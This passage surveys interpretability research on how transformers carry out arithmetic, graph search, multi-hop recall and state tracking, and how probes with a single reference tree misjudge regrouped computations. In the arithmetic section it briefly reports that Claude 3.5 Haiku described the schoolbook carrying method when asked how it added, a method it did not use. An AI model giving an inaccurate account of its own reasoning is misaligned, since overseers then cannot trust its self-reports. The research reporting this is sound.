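The July 2026 version of their paper covers 46 small models, almost all with two or three layers. Sixteen do addition, seven do subtraction and 23 do both. Early models failed on long cascades, so the researchers changed 60% of the training data to include more of the rare cases, partly by altering digits so that more pairs summed to 9. Of the 46 models, 29 then met the researchers' bar of fewer than ten failures per million questions on an operation. These were 13 addition models for numbers of up to 13 digits, 14 mixed models and two subtraction models.

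From the insides of the accurate models, the researchers derived an algorithm with these sub-tasks:

- SA is the last digit of a pair's sum.
- ST is the pair's symbol, 0, 1 or U. (The units pair is never U because nothing carries into it.)
- SV is the carry out of a column once TriAdd has taken all the lower columns into account.

The answer digit in column n is the last digit of SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁. In the hundreds column of 555 + 448, SA is 9 and SV, the carry from the tens, is 1, so the answer digit is 0.

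An automated search then looked for parts of each model that could perform these sub-tasks. A candidate "node" was usually one attention head or MLP at one token position. It had to attend to the right digits and come after the nodes it depended on, and removing it had to damage the answer in the expected way. All 27 accurate addition and mixed models had a full set of such nodes, though the heads involved differed between models. Because the search looked for the parts of one proposed algorithm, it can't rule out another algorithm that uses similar parts.

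To test whether these nodes are enough for addition, the researchers also kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit model and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The model retained 0.94 of its accuracy on addition, while keeping a random set of 48 nodes retained none. When the researchers used outputs from other problems instead of averages, the model retained only 0.62, so the other nodes can still interfere with the answer even if the selected nodes do most of the computation. These figures come from a single training run.

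### What the causal tests support

Quirke and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on two addition models and two mixed models, with six or eight digits. They used interchange interventions, which are activation patches that test whether part of a network behaves like a named variable in a proposed algorithm. Swapping activations between problems with different deciding carries changed only the answer digit that depended on the carry, and swapping them between problems with the same carry did not change it.

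They also used path patching, which replaces only what one part of the network sends to another. With it, they traced the carry to nodes near the end of the question, not to the "=" token. When they gradually moved the carry signal from one value to the other, the answer changed abruptly, as expected if the signal represents either 0 or 1.

These tests support three claims about the four models. The models compute a yes-or-no value for whether a digit pair produces a carry, and they do so at the position where they read that pair. Several redundant heads move the carry that accounts for multiple columns to the position of the answer digit. The last layers then combine this carry with the digit sum. The researchers rate their confidence in these results as medium to fairly high.

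The tests don't establish how the models combine the columns. A yes-or-no carry is "no" for both a pair that sums to 8 and one that sums to 9, but only the second passes on an incoming carry, so the models must distinguish them using other information. SA could provide it, because two digits can't add up to 19, so a last digit of 9 always means a sum of 9. A later layer could then look up the nearest pair that doesn't sum to 9, work upwards from the units, or merge blocks. Quirke and colleagues say they haven't shown that any single head selects the deciding digit, as a head would in a lookup.

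The timing doesn't show which of the three methods the model uses either. The proposed algorithm resolves all uncertainty by the "=" token. Probes instead found the resolved carry at the position where the model needs it for an answer digit, with a delay of two tokens for five or six digits and three tokens for eight. All three methods could finish that late.

The paper itself describes the algorithm with two different groupings. In the main text, the carry out of the hundreds is

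SV₂ = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST₂, ST₁), ST₀)

which starts from the high digits, following the reading order. The pseudocode for a five-digit model includes

SV₃ = TriAdd(ST₃, TriAdd(ST₂, SV₁))

which starts from the low digits. The researchers ran the algorithm as a Python program on a million sums without an error, but since TriAdd is associative, either version would pass this test. According to the pseudocode, the model also calculates one of the carries again at a later position and uses the earlier value only when the two disagree. If so, the computation isn't a tree in which each intermediate value appears once.

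The position of the second 4 in 555 + 448 would be a good place to look for the grouping that starts from the high digits. The 8 comes after this position, so the model can't yet resolve the carry there. If it has merged the two high pairs, a probe should find a value of U for the block. Researchers could then try to change that value while keeping the values of the separate pairs fixed, and check whether the first answer digit changes to match.

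### Parts that ablation misses

Subtraction has the same structure, with borrows instead of carries. A column produces a borrow if its top digit is smaller than the bottom one, blocks an incoming borrow if the top digit is larger, and passes the incoming borrow on if the two are equal. In the mixed models, many nodes handle both operations.

Removing parts one at a time to find a model's tree can miss branches the model uses, as happened with subtraction. In the six-digit mixed model, the selected nodes retained 0.89 of the original accuracy on addition, but only about half on subtractions with positive answers and 0.37 on those with negative answers. The search had missed heads in the last layer that bring the borrow to the answer. Removing one of these heads had almost no effect because others did the same job. Restoring about ten nodes brought accuracy back to at least 0.94 of the original.

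Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in small models that add three-digit numbers. The first of two layers separates sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, one head helps determine whether a digit needs a carry, and the final MLP adds it. Without that MLP, most digits that needed a carry were one too low, while most others were still right. The sums in this experiment were all below 1,000, so only the units and tens could produce a carry. Two columns can be grouped in only one way, so even a complete account of these models couldn't provide evidence for one grouping over another.

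### Heuristics in larger models

Kruthoff found some of the same patterns in language models with seven billion weights. Llemma 7B, for instance, got 87% of four-digit sums right. Its activations at first separated digit sums by whether they reached 10, and later by whether the answer needed a carry. The evidence is suggestive but isn't enough to identify an algorithm.

Other studies have found much less orderly methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without further training on arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to get most answers right. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. For 226 − 68, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180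 slightly raises the score of 158. Other neurons raise it for different reasons, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total score.

Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the matching problems by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Removing neurons of several types that applied to the same problem reduced it far more. This is good causal evidence that the model combines many overlapping rules. But the researchers defined the types of rule themselves. They also used only numbers up to 1,000, which Llama3-8B reads as single tokens, so the model never receives separate digits and has no columns to carry between. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

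Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, also uses a mixture of methods. Quirke and colleagues contrast this with the exact algorithm in their small models. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path needs the carry as a separate value. However, when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1, which is a chain of steps it didn't use.

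A transformer can also compute a carry from a weighted sum of the lower columns. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Shape of Addition* that Qwen3-4B does this, based on tests with sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the digit sum of the next lower column is multiplied by 1/10, the one below that by 1/100, and so on, and the carry is the whole part of the total. In 555 + 448, for example, the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones digits to 13. The total for the hundreds column is therefore 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, so the carry into it is 1.

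This method doesn't use a binary tree of carries. Small errors should matter most when the total is close to a whole number, as happens when several columns in a row sum to 9. If one column sums to 9, the smallest total with a carry is 1.00 and the largest without one is 0.98. With two such columns, the gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, and each further 9 makes it ten times smaller. Wen and colleagues found that the activations vary smoothly with this total and that the model's errors cluster between neighbouring digits. These results are consistent with a weighted sum, but they don't show that the model computes one to get the carry.

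The small and large models differ in training, size and sometimes how they split numbers into tokens, so the findings don't conflict. Quirke and colleagues deliberately trained on sums with long carry cascades, which are rare in ordinary text. A model that used only a short window of digits or a rough estimate would often get these sums wrong.

### Cached products in multiplication

Multiplication adds another stage, because a column can contain several products of digits. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8, the tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and the hundreds column is 1 × 3 = 3. After carrying, the answer is 408. The carries can be much larger than 1, reaching 35 in a product of two four-digit numbers.

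*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports that accuracy is lowest for the middle digits of the answer, where the most products overlap. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found the same digits hard to learn. Their two-layer model solved less than 1% of four-digit multiplications after ordinary training, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model reached 100% when its training examples initially included written intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed.

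In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number, and different positions store information about different pairs. When the model writes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs. Bai and colleagues describe this as a binary-tree-like graph that caches partial products and retrieves them later. But they infer the graph from attention patterns, which don't show when the multiplication happens. A first-layer head outputs only a weighted sum of what it copies from the two digits, so the model could do the multiplication right away or leave some of it until later.

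A probe also found a running total in the same model. This total is defined as in the schoolbook chain, by adding the products in a column to the carry from the column to its right. For 12 × 34, the totals are 8, 10 and 4, going from the ones column to the hundreds column. The model can therefore contain the values of a chain even though it gathers its inputs in a shallow tree.

Another model, trained without any written working but with an extra objective of predicting the running total, also learned to multiply. Representing the total is evidently useful, but we can't tell from this result how the first model obtains it.

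*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a more explicit carry in a small multiplication model whose answers have a space before each digit. The activations at each space encode the carry into the next digit, and across many examples these activations lie along a ring. The paper argues that large models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required them to learn one.

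## Where else do merging and step-by-step computation appear inside models?

Joining paths in a graph is another associative operation. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are connected by arrows (edges). If one path leads from A to B, another from B to C and a third from C to D, we can start by joining the first two or the last two, and either way we get the same path from A to D.

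A network can search a graph quickly by merging records. Suppose each vertex has a record of the vertices within four steps of it. If each vertex adds in the records of the farthest vertices in its own record, it then has a record of everything within eight steps. Repeating this merge in every layer doubles the range each time, as in a scan.

Reachability is also less strict than composing permutations, because sets of reachable vertices can overlap. Adding a vertex to a set a second time changes nothing, whereas including a permutation twice usually gives the wrong product, so blocks of permutations have to meet exactly.

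### Reachable sets that grow with each layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next vertex on a path from a start to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model has to search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Random graphs rarely require more than a step or two, so they built a training set with equal numbers of examples at each lookahead up to 20 and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was close to perfect on graphs of up to 41 vertices.

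A chain that adds one edge per layer can't search 20 steps in six layers, even if it works from both ends at once, so the model must extend its paths faster. To find out how, the researchers changed each attention weight one at a time to see which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see which vertices each important attention operation depended on, and used the results to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 inputs. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information about every vertex on the path to the final output. Path merging explained almost all examples in the trained models, and the method didn't find it in an untrained one.

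This is good evidence that the models merge paths, but not that the merging is balanced. An operation counts as a merge even if it adds only one vertex to a set. Saparov and colleagues also found that the share of merges joining the largest sets available at that layer was well below 100%. They point out that the model had more layers than it needed, so training gave it no reason to double its range every time. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but no more.

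Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. Among eight-layer models trained from 14 random starting points per graph size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Larger models didn't learn it more easily. Three layers were enough when the model could write out its search one vertex at a time, but it still had more trouble with larger graphs.

### A model that climbs and merges

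In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found step-by-step computation and merging in the same network. Their transformer has six layers with one attention head each. Given the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, followed by a goal and the root, it has to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

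In the first layer, the position of each edge's lower node collects the name of the upper node, and the last position collects the goal. In each later layer, the head at the last position finds the edge leading down to the node it has reached and copies that edge's upper node, so five layers can climb five edges. If a, b, c and d are the edges from the root down to the goal, this process groups them as a(b(cd)), the mirror image of the sequential grouping.

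To test this account, the researchers took pairs of trees with the same node at a given height above the goal and swapped the output of the head that should have found that node. On paths of up to five edges, the model performed nearly as well as it did without the swap.

For longer paths, the model does some of the climbing at positions in the edge list that hold nothing it still needs, such as commas, and uses them as working memory. Each of these "register tokens" climbs from another node while the last position climbs from the goal. The last position then finds a stored stretch of path that overlaps with its own and joins the two. When the researchers replaced the contents of the register tokens after the fourth layer, it made no difference on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but had a significant effect on longer ones.

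The resulting grouping is a tree whose branches are short chains. Each register token stores the result of climbing from one node, whereas a full segment product would contain the result for every node, just as the second half of the corridor walk needed an answer for every cell. The edge list comes before the goal, so a register token has to start climbing before the goal shows which part of the tree is needed. Its result helps only if the path from the goal passes through its starting node. As a fallback, the model favors children of the current node that aren't dead ends. In the graph search models, by contrast, every vertex keeps its own set, so the sets together cover every possible starting point.

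Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only one model in detail. They trained it on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root.

### Doubling in theory

Neither experiment found a model that doubles its range at every layer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that weights exist that can produce this doubling in the middle layers. In their construction, the first layer records the edges, the second gathers each vertex's direct neighbours, each middle layer doubles the search radius, and the last layer chooses the next vertex. With k ≥ 3 layers, the model can check 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. The width has to grow with the number of vertices, because each position must have room to store a set of them.

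The paper's proof about training is for a different model, which has two layers and searches one step at a time, moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and backtracking otherwise. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and part of the second in advance, and prove that the second layer learns where to attend during training. The trained model also works on graphs it wasn't trained on. For the doubling method, the paper proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

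### Questions with two hops

Most of the evidence for step-by-step computation in models trained on ordinary text comes from factual questions. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can go from the song to Stevie Wonder and then to his mother. Researchers call each step a hop and Stevie Wonder the bridge entity.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately. It checked whether mentioning the singer only through his song made the model recall him internally, and whether stronger recall helped the model use its stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, the model used this two-step route on more than 80% of prompts. But on average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first hop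 but not at the second.

Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to read the answers to two-hop questions from the activations at the last position. Depending on the model, they succeeded in 71% to 86% of the cases the model got right and in 33% to 65% of the cases it got wrong. The answer usually appeared by the middle-to-upper layers. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, early studies also found that models answered these questions better when activations from later layers were copied back into earlier ones. This would make sense if the model sometimes finds the bridge entity when few layers are left for the second hop.

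A bridge entity that appears before the answer is consistent with both a chain and a balanced tree. The song and the two relations make three elements, which have only two groupings. We can find the singer and then the singer's mother, or combine "singer of" and "mother of" into one relation and then apply it to the song. Both take two rounds, so neither has an advantage when there are few layers.

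Merging starts to save time with three hops. Suppose the question is where the singer's mother was born. A chain finds the singer, then his mother, then her birthplace. A balanced grouping finds the singer while it combines "mother of" and "birthplace of", then uses the combined relation to get from the singer to the birthplace without identifying the mother.

It isn't clear that a model could use the balanced grouping here. To combine the two relations before identifying the singer, it would need the birthplace of every person's mother. In graph search, all the vertices are in the prompt, so each position can store the entry for its own vertex. A factual question mentions only one entity, and the facts about the others are in the model's weights, where the model can look them up once it has identified the entity it needs. The segment product may therefore never exist inside the network,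 unless the model learned the combined relation directly during training, as it might for "grandmother of".

### Longer questions

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The models then had to answer new questions with two, three or four hops without writing intermediate steps. With enough training data, the models answered nearly all the questions correctly.

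In the four-hop model, probes found the bridge entities layer by layer, in the order of the chain. This is better evidence for step-by-step computation than any two-hop result, because a balanced grouping could skip some of the bridge entities. The number of layers required also grew linearly with the number of hops, although linear and logarithmic growth are hard to tell apart between two and four hops. Transformers learned to double the number of hops they covered with each layer when Sanford and colleagues gave them a chain of pointers, but those pointers were all in the prompt.

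The size of a combined relation may partly explain the difference. In this dataset, a relation links each of 100 people at one level to one of 100 at the next. Identifying a person takes about 7 bits, while storing the combination of two relations takes about 664. A model could perhaps hold that much, but it would have to assemble the combination from 200 separate facts.

The models also needed far more data as the questions got longer. Two hops took 20,000 training questions, three took ten times as many, and four a hundred times as many. The number of possible combinations of relations seems to be the main cause. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the four-hop task took no more data than the two-hop task.

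Models trained on ordinary text follow the order of the hops less neatly. Liu, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B real questions with up to four hops. They copied activations into a second prompt and let the model continue it, to see which entities the activations encoded. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came before the answer, as in the earlier studies. On four-hop questions, Llama3-8B's final answer was readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the end of the subject's name only from layer 5.6. GPT-J-6B's averages don't show this reversal, with the first bridge entity appearing at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5, but they are based on only the 42 four-hop questions it got right.

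An answer that is readable before the bridge entities isn't evidence of merging, because in every grouping the final product comes last. The answer must have come from somewhere else, at least at first. The researchers suggest that the early layers recall many loosely related entities, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Their interventions suggest that this early recall affects the final choice, especially in the weaker model and on questions with more hops. The process they describe is closer to the overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic than to a chain or a tree.

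The method isn't very reliable either. Even when Llama3-8B had learned every fact involved, it answered only 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions correctly.

### Writing the states down

A model that writes out each state makes a new pass through its layers for every step, so it gains little from a balanced grouping. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to write out states this way and biased attention towards recent positions to discourage a shortcut. The transformers kept working on sequences longer than those in training.

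Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer can learn the step-by-step solution through training. In their task, each variable in a list is defined by applying an action to another variable, and the model writes out the values in order. After training, the model's attention concentrates on the value it has just written and the definition it needs next.

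One version of the task is to track a single object as permutations move it from place to place, like following one cup as several are shuffled. Zhang and Li's standard transformers never learned to do this without writing out the states. With written states, even a one-layer transformer can do it for five cups, although the five-cup machine is unsolvable and fixed-depth transformers probably can't simulate it at every length in a single pass.

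How far the solution extends to longer problems depends on the actions. Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained on short problems can solve much longer ones if exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with rotations of a ring. With permutations of cups, many actions have the same effect on the tracked cup. Training then leaves the attention less focused, and the model can handle problems only a constant factor longer than those in training. Each round of training on its own solutions doubles the length of the problems it trains on and can solve, but the model still computes one state after another.

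### Tracking variables in code

Code provides a more natural version of the same task, because a line such as "a, b, c = b, c, a" permutes the values of three variables. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, on Python sessions with 64 such commands on five variables. Print statements revealed part of the state at regular intervals. When each command swapped only two variables, accuracy fell quickly as the gap between print statements grew from one command to four. When each command rearranged all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

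Pythia-160M is smaller than Qwen, but it learned to track permutations of five objects for about 100 steps when Li and colleagues trained it on the full state at every position. Qwen's failure is therefore more likely due to the sparse print statements than to its size. A transformer that Siems and colleagues trained from scratch also failed, while a recurrent network with the same number of weights learned the task and still worked on longer sessions.

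Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested a transformer trained to write the complete state of a program after every command. On permutations of five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most errors came from copying the next command incorrectly, not from updating the state. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, the model's final state was still correct 90% of the time after 128 steps. If every step is equally likely to go wrong, that is about one error in 1,200 steps.

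The failures also suggest that the model relies on the states it has written. When it miscopied a single command, all the later states were wrong, as we would expect if it computed each state from the previous one. A model that worked out each state from the full program, which stays in the prompt, could have recovered.

None of these studies tests the grouping inside a frontier model of 2026. Rahmani also ran GPT-5 on the permutation task and found that its accuracy fell with length, but this tested only its final answers. Researchers could test the grouping in a larger model whose activations they can access. They would hide the printed states and look for the combined effect of a few commands in the middle of the program, which a balanced grouping would need but a chain would not.

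## How does a left-to-right reference tree misjudge a regrouped computation?

Suppose Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. We can prove that Erin is white by first concluding that she is rough. We can also combine the two rules into "cold people are white" and apply that to Erin. These are the two ways to group the three premises, and both are valid proofs. An evaluator whose reference tree contains only the first proof will mark a model down if it doesn't conclude that Erin is rough.

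Hou and colleagues discuss this example in an appendix to their study of reasoning trees. They leave such cases out of their logic experiments because they don't know which of the two proofs a language model uses. Their method, MechanisticProbe, makes it easy to see how the choice of tree affects a score.

### How MechanisticProbe works

One of the three tasks is to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model for each k from 1 to 8. The reference tree has a single step, with the k smallest numbers as candidates and the k-th smallest as the answer. The other two tasks use LLaMA, a language model with seven billion weights. ProofWriter is a set of logic puzzles like the one about Erin, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) is a set of school science questions. The reference trees for both tasks come from annotated datasets.

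LLaMA computes millions of attention weights for a 100-token prompt. Hou and colleagues keep only the weights from the last token, where the model predicts the answer, and average them over the heads in each layer. For LLaMA, they also pool the tokens of each statement and drop layers whose attention the model doesn't need. On ProofWriter, with four examples in the prompt, this leaves 19 of LLaMA's 32 layers and one number per layer for each statement.

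Two classifiers use these numbers. The first predicts whether a statement belongs to the reference tree. The second predicts the height of each statement that does, starting at 0 for the leaves and rising towards the answer. Each reference tree has only one node at any height above 0, so the heights are enough to reconstruct it. Both classifiers use the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new statement the label of the most similar statements in a labelled set. The researchers chose this simple method so that the probe itself would learn as little of the task as possible.

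Some of this can succeed by luck, so the researchers repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If F is the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses, the probing score is

(F − F_random) / (1 − F_random)

For k = 2, the height classifier gets 0.995 on the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.732 on the random network, which gives a score of 0.98. Here are some of the results, with all figures out of 100:

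| Model and task | Task accuracy | Usefulness score | Height score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning, k = 2 | 0 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned, k = 2 | 99.4 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned, k = 8 | 91.3 | 78.7 | 93.9 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| LLaMA, ARC, depth 1 | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |
| LLaMA, ARC, depth 2 | 55.4 | 96.5 | 53.4 |

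On ProofWriter, irrelevant statements make the useful ones much harder to identify, but the probe can still usually recover the useful statements' heights. Across random batches of ProofWriter questions, the height score had a correlation of 0.71 with LLaMA's accuracy, compared with 0.27 for the usefulness score.

Hou and colleagues also removed attention heads from GPT-2. Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to the size of the numbers reduced accuracy sharply, while removing 40% of heads, starting with those most sensitive to position, had little effect on it. They conclude that the model reasons by following the reference tree. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes, so the experiment shows that these heads matter but not which tree they help compute.

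### If the model used the other proof

In the reference tree for Erin, the fact about her has height 0 and the two rules have heights 1 and 2. If the model combines the rules first, the rules have heights 0 and 1 and the fact has height 2. An evaluator who inferred the heights from the order in which the model used the statements would therefore mark all three wrong.

MechanisticProbe would behave differently, because its classifier learns from examples that carry the reference labels. Hou and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from how the classifier works. Suppose the attention weights show only when the model uses each statement, and the model always combines the rules first. Then the statement it uses last is always the one labelled 0. The classifier can learn this association and score perfectly even though the model never followed the reference tree.

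Now suppose the model uses each proof half the time. The statement it uses last is labelled 2 in half the examples and 0 in the other half. The other two statements are just as ambiguous, so the classifier can get only about half the labels right. If a random network gets a third right, the score is (1/2 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/4, even though every proof is valid.

A high height score therefore means that the attention weights consistently separate the statements' roles. To find out which tree the model used, we also need to know when it used each statement. Hou and colleagues have some evidence of this timing from ProofWriter, where LLaMA's attention picks out the statements at height 0 by the second layer and those at height 1 in the middle layers.

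Regrouping can't affect the ProofWriter scores in the table, because the researchers kept only trees of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data, and a single step can't be regrouped. It also can't affect the scores for finding the k-th smallest number. A model could find that number by merging blocks of numbers and keeping the k smallest from each merged pair, which is an associative operation, but the reference tree has no brackets to compare with that grouping. ARC is less clear, because the researchers kept trees of depth 2 there. Regrouping might partly explain the lower height score at depth 2, or three heights might just be harder to separate than two.

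Using only the last token's attention would cause a further problem with a scan. With eight elements, the last position fetches values from positions 6, 5 and 3. It never attends to the other four earlier positions, whose elements also affect the answer but are merged at other positions. On the task of finding the second-smallest number, Hou and colleagues checked the attention from all positions and reached the same conclusions as they had from the last position alone. That check doesn't carry over to a task in which the intermediate positions do most of the merging.

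In *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025) raise a related objection to this line of work. People solve the same task through different kinds of reasoning, so evidence of a reasoning tree in a model doesn't show which kind the model uses. Their experiments trace how GPT-2 identifies the recipient in a sentence, a task that doesn't involve choosing where to put brackets.

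Newer probes recover more structure but still rely on a single reference. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) probes activations instead of attention weights. The model receives the full problem and one statement from the reference proof, and the probe predicts the statement's depth in the proof and which other statements it connects to. The score is the F1 between the recovered connections and those in the reference. Performance drops sharply when the labels are shuffled, so the probe isn't fitting arbitrary structure. *H-Probes*, a 2026 paper on tree depth and distance, also uses shuffled baselines. But shuffling compares the reference with a meaningless structure rather than with another valid proof. And if "cold people are white" isn't a node in the reference, a probe of this kind doesn't test for it.

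### How much do the two trees have in common?

Suppose a model has to output only the product of n = 2^k elements, and we directly compare the intermediate values in the sequential and balanced trees. Each tree has n − 1 internal values, counting the final product. In the sequential tree, these are the prefix products of every length from 2 to n. The balanced tree contains only the prefix products of lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^k, so the two trees share k values.

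The two trees share even fewer steps if a step means combining the same two inputs. To get a prefix of length 2^j, the sequential tree adds one element to a prefix of length 2^j − 1, while the balanced tree joins two halves of length 2^(j−1). These steps are the same only when j = 1, where both trees combine a with b.

| Elements | Internal values in each tree | Values in common | Steps in common |
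|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1 |

In the earlier example with four permutations, the evaluator would look for 32514, 31524 and 31425. A model that uses the balanced grouping computes the first and the last, but instead of 31524 it computes 21354, which the reference tree doesn't contain.

With eight elements, a model that makes no mistakes scores 3/7 (43%) for its values and 1/7 (14%) for its steps. With 64 elements, it scores under 10% for values and under 2% for steps. Even these value scores are inflated, because one of the shared values is the final product, which every correct computation contains.

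The balanced tree shares three of its seven values with the sequential tree, while a random grouping shares 7/3 on average, or about 2.3. This average comes from counting how many of the 429 groupings of eight elements contain each block of the sequential tree (132 contain ab, 84 contain abc, and so on). By this measure, a network that carries out a perfectly regular procedure looks barely more organised than one whose brackets are arbitrary. The mirror image of the sequential tree, a(b(c(…))), scores lowest because it shares only the final product.

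These misjudgments are false negatives, meaning the test rejects a correct computation. They get worse on longer inputs, so an evaluator could easily conclude from the falling score that the model's reasoning breaks down on longer problems, even if its answers remain correct.

### When the model outputs every state

The result changes completely in state tracking, where every prefix product is an output. A scan on eight elements computes all seven values in the sequential tree, but it puts them together differently. Here 2–5 again stands for a₂a₃a₄a₅:

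| Prefix | Inputs in the chain | Inputs in the scan | Layer in the chain | Layer in the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–2 | 0–1 and 2 | 0 and 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0–3 | 0–2 and 3 | 0–1 and 2–3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0–4 | 0–3 and 4 | 0 and 1–4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0–5 | 0–4 and 5 | 0–1 and 2–5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0–6 | 0–5 and 6 | 0–2 and 3–6 | 6 | 3 |
| 0–7 | 0–6 and 7 | 0–3 and 4–7 | 7 | 3 |

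The scan scores seven out of seven on a test for values. On a test for steps it scores one out of seven, because only the first prefix has the same two inputs in both procedures. Its result on a test for order depends on how strict the test is. Of the 21 pairs of prefixes, the scan computes 14 in the same order as the chain and the other seven simultaneously. It would fail a test that requires one new state per layer, but it would pass one that only checks for reversals, because it never computes a longer prefix before a shorter one.

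The opposite error is a false positive for the sequential tree, in which a researcher reads every intermediate state from a model's activations and wrongly concludes that the model goes through the states one at a time. The scan produces the same readings, and for parity, so would a separate count at each position. The scan's other ten products would expose the error, but a sequential reference gives the researcher no reason to look for them.

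A similar problem has come up with latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of writing them as text. Researchers had interpreted certain readings from these models as a graph search or a hidden scratchpad for arithmetic. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares the models with controls that lack the proposed mechanism. Some controls show the same patterns, so the patterns alone don't establish the mechanism.

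### How evaluators of written proofs handle this

Automatic graders of written proofs have for years had to handle proofs with several valid forms. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), a model is trained to explain answers to science questions as trees of statements. Sometimes the reference tree combines three statements in a single step, while the model combines two of them first and then adds the third. The model then gets 100% for using the right statements but 0% for its steps, although its explanation is valid. The researchers judged 50 trees by hand and accepted 58%, while the automatic comparison with the reference accepted about 36%. They name different valid structures as the most common reason for mis-scoring, though differences in grouping don't account for the whole gap.

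*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) comes closer to the example about Erin. Each problem gives a fact and a chain of rules, such as that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous. The reference proof applies the rules to Fae one at a time. If a model first writes that no cat is herbivorous, it has combined two rules before applying either to Fae. The paper calls this step "broadly valid", because it needs a rule of deduction that the reference proofs don't use. Such a step counts as valid under the paper's more permissive scores but not under its strict one.

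Across 48 experiments with GPT-3 models, the most permissive score agreed best with the share of correct answers, and the strict score may underestimate a model's reasoning, according to the paper. However, regrouping wasn't the main reason for the difference. In the longest proofs about invented categories, only 2.4% of the steps were broadly valid. All eight worked examples in the prompts followed the chain, so little in the prompts encouraged the models to write anything else. A low rate of regrouping in written proofs also doesn't show what happens between layers, where saving depth is an advantage.

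One solution is to collect more references. *HOLogicBench* (2026) accepts any of a set of derivations that contain no unnecessary steps, and its problems have 192 such derivations on average. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every minimal set of premises that proves the conclusion, between 2 and 19 per problem. Under *LogicGraph*'s definition of a path, ((ab)c)d and (ab)(cd) are the same because they use the same premises, so a model loses no marks for regrouping.

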